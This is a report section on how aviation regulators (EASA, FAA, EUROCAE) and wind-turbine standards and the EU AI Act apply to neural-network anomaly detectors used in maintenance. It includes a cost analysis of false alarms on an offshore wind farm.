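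Dividing six variables, such as outside temperature, airport altitude, weight, engine age, climb rate and bleed setting, into five intervals each gives 15,625 boxes, one for each combination. The 71,451 flights in *Pneuma* would average fewer than five per box, and many boxes would be empty because flights cluster around common conditions. Ten variables would give almost 10 million boxes.

Some combinations are impossible, so the developer can remove those boxes with a physical argument. For combinations that are rare but possible, the developer must either collect more data or narrow the domain. Narrowing takes less work, but the airline must then keep its inspections for every flight outside the domain.

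### Learning assurance

EASA replaces the tracing of code to requirements with learning assurance. Conventional development follows a V shape, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA's version is a W because it adds a second V for the learning. Engineers specify and collect the data, then train and verify the network. They then convert it into software for the computer that will run it and verify it again, because rounding numbers to fit a small onboard computer can change the network's scores.

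A reviewer would want to know how the developers of the bleed-air detector chose their healthy flights, how long before each known fault they stopped treating flights as healthy, and whether they tested on aircraft that the network had never seen. *Pneuma* splits its data by time, which would not satisfy the requirement for unseen aircraft. The developers should also train the network several times from different random starting weights to show that the error rates don't depend on those weights, and test it with small sensor errors and missing readings.

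Learning assurance shows that the developers worked carefully, but they can still produce a detector that misses most faults. The 2024 concept paper treats learning assurance as evidence to combine with a safety assessment, which must account for the uncertainty in a learned system's output. It also has a section on reducing the remaining risk. Using a fixed temperature limit alongside an autoencoder is one way to do this.

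*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for giving developers only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the network. For example, a developer who assumes that a valve fails safely if the fault is caught within 20 flights must connect that assumption to a particular data set and error rate.

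### Explanations and human factors

EASA separates the explanations that developers and investigators need from those that users need during operation. A developer may want to know which inputs drive the anomaly score across thousands of flights, while a maintenance engineer needs to know what to inspect. The engineer can't work that out from a score of 0.8 against a threshold of 0.7, but could from a message such as "the left valve opened four seconds later than on its last 50 flights".

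Such an explanation can still be wrong, because an autoencoder's largest error may appear on a healthy sensor. The airline should therefore also check how often the explanations led engineers to the right component.

EASA warns in the 2026 paper that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Engineers were in the loop on G-REDL, for example, and misjudged the particle. The person in the loop needs training, a clear responsibility and a workable way to override the system. For a detector that prompts inspections, this means naming who may dismiss an alarm and what they must check first.

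Engineers may also lose skills they no longer practise. Waller's presentation of the agency's plans, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists de-skilling among the ethical objectives and moves over-reliance to human factors. Both matter for an airline that replaces some inspections and keeps others. A technician who rarely opens a system may be slower to recognise damage when an alarm leads to an inspection.

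### Monitoring after approval

The airline would still have obligations after approval. EASA recommends that authorities ask how an applicant will detect declining performance, drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour. For the bleed-air detector, the airline would have to record every alarm, every inspection result, every fault found without an alarm, and the version of the network in use. It should also agree in advance on what result would make it restore the old inspections.

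If an authority approves one set of weights, each retrained version needs a new assessment, which would hardly be practical for All Nippon Airways' compressor method. The authority could instead approve the training procedure, with limits on the data and on the results of each check.

### The proposal of November 2025

EASA's proposal is partly a response to the EU's AI Act. Article 108 of the act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules for AI used as a safety component must take into account the act's requirements for high-risk AI, most of which do not apply directly to aviation products. These requirements include risk management, data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. A cockpit alert might well count as a safety component, but a program that only ranks old flights for an analyst probably would not.

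On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness and guidance on how to comply. The specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems, and include supervised and unsupervised learning. They are not tied to any particular technology, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, so the same framework could apply to an LSTM, an autoencoder or later kinds of model.

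The framework is generic, and a second proposal is meant to link it to the rules for particular activities. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms of reference for the work, lists the regulations EASA intends to amend. For anomaly detectors, the important ones are the continuing airworthiness rules, which govern maintenance, and the air operations rules, which govern flight data monitoring. Until EASA writes those amendments, an airline can't tell exactly when a ground-based detector would need approval or who would have to apply for it.

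### The position in late 2026

EASA planned a three-month consultation, according to the agency's announcement, which is reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA's consultation register shows a closing date of 10 March 2026, four months after the consultation began. Six months after it closed, EASA had still not published its responses, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The final text could still differ from the proposal.

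AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal was due in 2026. It had still not appeared in September. Slow progress is understandable because the second proposal depends on the framework in the first, but maintenance users are still waiting for the part that affects them most.

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also covers Level 3 systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Most anomaly detectors don't need these additions, but they would matter if a manufacturer wanted to connect a detector to automatic controls.

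In the September paper to the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA offers the EU's approach as a source of common terms and questions, without asking them to copy it. EASA suggests that authorities begin by finding out where organisations already use AI in safety-related work. That is sensible for anomaly detectors, because airlines can buy them as part of a maintenance service and may not know how much of the service depends on a learned model.

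### ED-324/ARP6983

EASA's objectives allow for an industry standard that explains how to meet them. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, and the engineering society SAE International have worked on one since 2019, through a joint committee with members from industry, authorities and universities. EUROCAE calls the standard ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

The standard adds the missing step between system requirements and code. Developers specify the data and the learned model, train and verify the model, and then hand over an exact description of it to be implemented as ordinary software or hardware. Programmers can trace their code to that description using conventional methods. The new evidence is about whether the model itself meets the system requirements.

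EUROCAE opened the draft of ED-324 for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In the same month, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while the EUROCAE working group's page gave 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's annual report, posted in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026), and it does not appear to have been published since. Even after publication, EASA or the FAA would have to recognize the standard before developers could rely on it for approval.

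The first version covers only supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer, and only training completed before use. This scope suits the classifiers in *Pneuma*, which learned from flights labelled as normal or faulty. It fits detectors trained only on normal data less well.

Some of those detectors might still qualify. A model that predicts a bearing's temperature from power and outside temperature learns from correct answers, the measured temperatures. A developer could use the standard to support the claim that the model's predictions are accurate to within 2 °C on healthy machines. But the developer would still need separate evidence that a large prediction error indicates a fault, because the training data contain no faults.

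An autoencoder is harder to classify because its correct output is its own input. A developer might argue that this makes it supervised too, but an authority could reasonably reply that copying sensor readings isn't the function the airline wants approved. EASA's proposal explicitly covers unsupervised learning, so the developer would have a regulatory framework but no matching industry standard, and would have to agree many of the details with EASA.

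The restriction to training before use would exclude thresholds that keep learning in service, such as adaptive conformal thresholds. A network that engineers retrain on the ground each year could still qualify if they assess each new version as a change.

### The US approach

The FAA has published a plan for AI but no proposal as detailed as EASA's. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours working within the existing safety system, starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. A frozen autoencoder is learned AI, while an adaptive threshold is learning AI and would need continuing assurance for as long as it is used.

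For maintenance, the more relevant document is the FAA's 2022 advisory circular AC 43-218, on integrated aircraft health management. It explains how an airline can get authorization to use a health management system in its maintenance programme. It covers such systems in general and isn't a standard for neural networks. An airline that wanted maintenance credit for a learned detector could therefore apply, but it would still have to agree with the FAA on what evidence is adequate for the learned part. The FAA's guidance on helicopter maintenance credit gives some idea of how demanding that could be.

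Equipment installed on the aircraft would go through certification. The FAA can add special conditions where existing rules don't cover a new feature. This lets a project go ahead before general rules exist, but makes the requirements hard for other developers to predict.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work between 2021 and 2024, evaluates methods of verifying learned systems and acknowledges that it is still unclear how to certify them with confidence. Its examples include flight control and collision avoidance, which are more critical than most maintenance detectors.

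### Objections from industry and crews

Developers can fairly complain that EASA asks for evidence nobody yet knows how to produce, such as evidence that a data set is complete. EASA has responded by funding research, and it describes the two-year MLEAP project as a search for concrete ways to comply with learning assurance. But the methods tested in that project still needed expert analysis to judge whether a data set was complete, so the complaint remains fair for now, at least for complex domains.

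Heavy requirements could also delay useful safety tools. EASA accepts that some AI applications demonstrably improve safety, and it wants to encourage controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. Its proposed exemption for independently verified tools would do the most to reduce delays. An airline that uses alarms only to add inspections could introduce a detector cheaply and collect the evidence it would later need to request approval for wider uses.

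In an EASA survey of aviation professionals published in September 2025, about two thirds of respondents rejected at least one proposed use of AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. Their concerns included privacy, liability, security and the limits of AI's performance. A respondent who opposed an AI co-pilot might still welcome AI's help with maintenance.

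Pilots have a particular interest in privacy, because a flight-data detector scores how they fly. EU rules require flight data monitoring to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of the data. In the United States, the FAA generally doesn't use data from approved FOQA programmes for enforcement, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. These protections should also cover a neural network's alarms, but such alarms are harder for a crew to dispute. A crew can challenge an exceedance by pointing to the limit and the recorded value, but an alarm that only marks an approach as unusual gives them nothing specific to answer. An airline should therefore have an analyst establish what happened before anyone contacts the crew.

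Suppliers often respond to worries about control by promising that a person will decide. Ryan reports that Kairós Aeroespacial, whose cockpit assistant was a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026, says "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That is a reasonable reply when the pilot can see the evidence and has time to weigh it. It is much weaker when a maintenance engineer signs an aircraft back into service after a detector has raised no alarm. The engineer is responsible for the decision but can check what the network missed only by doing the inspection it was supposed to replace.

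## What would be required on a wind farm?

A wind-farm operator can act on an anomaly detector's alarms without the kind of approval an airline might need. Turbine standards focus on the separate systems that stop a turbine in an emergency, and the guidance on condition monitoring doesn't appear to limit false alarms or missed faults. The EU's AI Act could add legal duties, but probably not for a detector that only advises maintenance staff. The operator therefore has to decide how good the alarms must be, and that decision is mostly financial unless someone's safety depends on the alarms.

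### Control and protection functions

The main turbine standards are the IEC 61400 series from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC's *Wind turbines* (2005), an older edition of the part on design, distinguishes control functions from protection functions. Control functions keep the turbine within its operating limits, for example by changing the angle of the blades as the wind rises. Protection functions keep it within its design limits, the extreme values its designers allowed for.

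The *Guideline for the Certification of Wind Turbines*, from the certification company Germanischer Lloyd, or GL (2010), gave each of the two systems its own overspeed trip point.

| Rotor speed | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to the maximum operating speed | Normal operation |
| Cut-out speed | The control system shuts the turbine down |
| Activation speed | The safety system takes over |
| Maximum overspeed | The rotor must never exceed this, even briefly |

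The safety system overrides the control system, and no single failure, such as a broken sensor, may disable it. Designers could ignore the chance of two independent parts failing together, but had to treat the failure of parts that depend on each other as a single failure. GL recommended at least performance level d for protection functions. The machinery standard that defines these levels sets d at less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

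The current edition, IEC's *Wind energy generation systems* (2019), still has separate requirements for control and protection functions, as well as requirements for independence and common-cause failures. According to the trade magazine Windtech International, it also lets manufacturers build the protection tasks into a single programmed control system designed for safety.

A detector that reads SCADA data normally belongs to neither group, because it doesn't adjust the turbine and is far too slow to protect it. A rotor that loses its electrical load can overspeed within seconds, but SCADA supplies one average every ten minutes, and the alarm counter described earlier needs at least 12 hours. The detector would also miss far more faults than is acceptable for overspeed protection.

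The requirements change if the operator connects the detector to the controller. Where control functions used vibration or load monitoring to reduce the loads on a turbine, GL required an analysis of every possible fault in the systems involved, including its causes, its effects and how it could be detected. A detector that cut power whenever a bearing ran hot should get the same analysis, which would have to include the detector's missed faults and false alarms. If the designers relied on that power cut to keep the turbine within its design limits, the detector would be part of a protection function.

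### Standards and certificates for monitoring

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate guideline for monitoring. The second edition, ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of wind turbines* (2026), came out in June with mainly editorial changes, and it excludes safety monitoring systems. It helps operators choose which faults to monitor by giving each one a priority number:

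n<sub>MP</sub> = f<sub>CR</sub> × f<sub>FMP</sub>

The first factor rates how critical the component is, based on considerations such as lost production, repair, damage to other parts and failure rate. The second rates how easily monitoring can detect the fault and how much warning it gives. A gearbox fault with months of warning would therefore rank above an equally critical one that develops overnight.

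The guideline calls for "reliable alarms", raised only when confidence in the diagnosis and prognosis is high, because access to offshore turbines is limited and costly. It doesn't specify a maximum false-alarm rate. Its emphasis on confidence also favours high alarm thresholds, which lead to more missed faults.

ISO notes that no standards yet exist to ensure that AI algorithms perform well. It regards AI as an assistant to the diagnostic specialist, who is still needed for complex cases such as several faults at once. It also holds that AI can't replace condition monitoring, because AI makes estimates while condition monitoring detects actual faults. This overstates the difference for the detectors covered here, since a vibration alarm is also an inference from sensor readings, but the advice to keep conventional monitoring is sound.

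Operators and manufacturers can also get monitoring certified. *Certification of condition monitoring* (DNV, 2016) covers the development and installation of monitoring systems, the evaluation and storage of measurements, and what staff must do when a value exceeds its limit. DNV's summary lists no required recall or false-alarm rate. A certificate is therefore good evidence of an orderly monitoring process, but an operator would still have to ask for the error rates. A separate DNV standard covers control and protection systems (DNV, 2016).

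A certificate that DNV (2025) issued for a system that detects ice on blades is valid for two years and requires approval for design changes. An operator who wanted to certify a neural network would need to agree beforehand whether retraining it counts as a design change. DNV also has a recommended practice on the assurance of AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671, but it isn't specific to turbines.

### Is the detector a safety component under the AI Act?

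A turbine detector could count as a high-risk system under the AI Act in two ways. It could be a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, or a safety component of a regulated product, such as machinery.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on both routes on 19 May 2026. For infrastructure, according to a law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system is high-risk only if it meets three conditions:

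- Its intended use is as a safety component, which directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
- That use concerns the management and operation of the infrastructure.
- The organisation using it has been designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

Because of the third condition, the same software could be high-risk at a large power company and unregulated at a small wind farm.

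The first condition is the difficult one. The draft's list of safety functions includes detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise physical integrity if ignored. A failing bearing can destroy a gearbox and might start a fire, so a gearbox detector seems to qualify. The draft also classes an AI system as high-risk if it looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown procedures.

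But the draft excludes systems that only optimise performance or cost. In one of its examples, predictive maintenance software for a gas pipeline is not high-risk if the existing safety systems continue to work independently. Most turbine detectors are similar, because the overspeed protection works whether or not the detector raises an alarm. On this reading, a detector that prompts gearbox inspections is probably not a safety component.

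The argument is weaker for faults that the protection system can't stop. Overspeed protection won't prevent a cracked blade from breaking at normal speed. If an operator used a detector to decide whether a blade was safe to keep turning, or to replace a safety inspection, no independent system would catch its mistakes, and the pipeline example would no longer apply.

The product route matters mainly to manufacturers. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) identify safety components as one of the main categories to consider for AI in machines. A turbine maker that built a neural network into the protection system would have to examine this route closely and check whether the product needs an independent conformity assessment. An operator's separate program for planning maintenance is much less likely to qualify.

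The two routes have different deadlines, both postponed from 2 August 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox lists 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and August 2028 for regulated products. A wind farm's detector would therefore fall under the 2027 deadline if it counted as a safety component in electricity supply, and the 2028 deadline if it counted only as a safety component of the turbine.

High-risk infrastructure systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030. Retraining a network every year on new data, with the same inputs and purpose, seems less likely to count as a significant change than connecting it to the turbine's controls. Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a number.

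### The precision at which alarms pay

No rule sets the acceptable error rate, so an operator can start from costs. All the prices in this example are assumptions chosen to show the method.

| Item | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Offshore inspection after an alarm | €20,000 |
| Gearbox failure, including lost output | €800,000 |
| Planned repair after a correct alarm | €300,000 |

A correct alarm saves €500,000 before the cost of the inspection. If p is the precision, s the saving from a correct alarm and c the cost of an inspection, then

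average gain per alarm = p × s − c

break-even precision = c / s = 20,000 / 500,000 = 4%

So alarms could pay for themselves even if 24 out of 25 were false. Recall determines how much the operator saves in total, but it doesn't affect the break-even point.

The break-even precision is sensitive to the assumptions. If only half of the correct alarms come early enough to avoid the failure, it doubles to 8%. If instead the early repair saves only €100,000, it rises to 20%. Stopping an 8-megawatt turbine until a team can reach it loses about €6,000 a day, assuming it would have run at 45% of capacity with electricity at €70 per megawatt-hour. Ten days of waiting for calm weather would raise the cost of each alarm to about €80,000 and the break-even precision to 16%.

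Reaching even 4% may be hard, because serious failures are rare. The masked-autoencoder study recorded 22 gearbox and generator failures in about 1,000 turbine-years, or 2.2 a year for a farm of 100 turbines. Suppose each failure is as costly as the gearbox failure in the table, and the detector performs like the method chosen for the locked test on 13 turbines. It would then catch 5 of every 18 failures, or about 0.6 a year.

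That detector also raised false alarms in 4 of 19 normal cases. The benchmark's test periods last at most 98 days, so the 19 cases cover at most 5.1 turbine-years. This implies at least 0.78 false alarms per turbine per year, or about 78 for the whole farm.

| | Inspect after every alarm | Analyst first rejects 90% of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms per year | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| False alarms per year | 78 | 7.8 |
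| Precision | 0.8% | 7% |
| Cost of inspections | €1.58 million | €0.17 million |
| Savings | €0.31 million | €0.31 million |
| Net result | −€1.27 million | +€0.14 million |

The estimate is rough because it rests on four false alarms, all from one wind farm, and on a simple statistical method instead of a neural network. The detector might also catch cheaper faults that the calculation leaves out. Still, the estimate shows how much the result depends on reviewing each alarm before sending a boat. An analyst who compares the turbine with its neighbours and checks for a broken sensor can turn a large loss into a modest gain, provided the analyst doesn't also reject correct alarms.

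### When cost becomes safety

The calculation assumes that a missed fault leaves the operator no worse off than having no detector, which is true only if the operator keeps doing everything it did before installing one. ISO lists continued operation under fault conditions, perhaps with restrictions, among the benefits of condition monitoring. That is reasonable for a known fault that engineers are watching, but it is dangerous to keep a damaged turbine running merely because there has been no alarm, especially if the damage is in a blade or another part that the detector's sensors don't cover.

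Restarting a turbine after an emergency stop raises the same problem. GL required a qualified person to deal with the cause before releasing the turbine. If that person worked remotely, somebody had to check the outside of the turbine first, and the main components inside had to be confirmed undamaged during start-up by camera, microphone or similar means. GL also limited the number of remote releases. A normal anomaly score would be a poor substitute for these checks because the detector needs readings from a turbine that is already running, possibly with a damaged part.

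False alarms also put people at risk. ISO describes access to the nacelle, the housing at the top of the tower, as difficult and potentially dangerous. If three technicians attended each of the 79 inspections in the first column of the table, they would make 474 transfers between vessel and turbine in a year, almost all because of false alarms. The break-even formula does not include the cost of injuries. An operator can reduce the exposure by adding non-urgent checks to visits that are already planned, but only if the alarm comes early enough for the check to wait.

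An alarm that stops turbines automatically creates a different hazard, because the same network may run on every turbine in the farm. A heatwave or a faulty software update could then stop them all at once. If a hundred 8-megawatt turbines stopped in a strong wind, the grid would lose 800 megawatts. On the assumptions above, stopping the farm for an average day would cost about €600,000, and the sudden loss of power could also cause problems for the grid operator. It would also be harder to argue that such a detector plays no part in the safe operation of the electricity supply.

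The software should therefore have a cap on how many turbines it can stop without a person's approval, and staff should treat simultaneous alarms as a possible data fault until they have checked. The cap must never apply to the turbines' own protection functions. When the detector stops a turbine, it should normally request an ordinary shutdown rather than an emergency stop. IEC requires designers to analyse emergency stops as a separate load case, and a bearing that has been slightly warm for 12 hours is little reason to brake the rotor hard.
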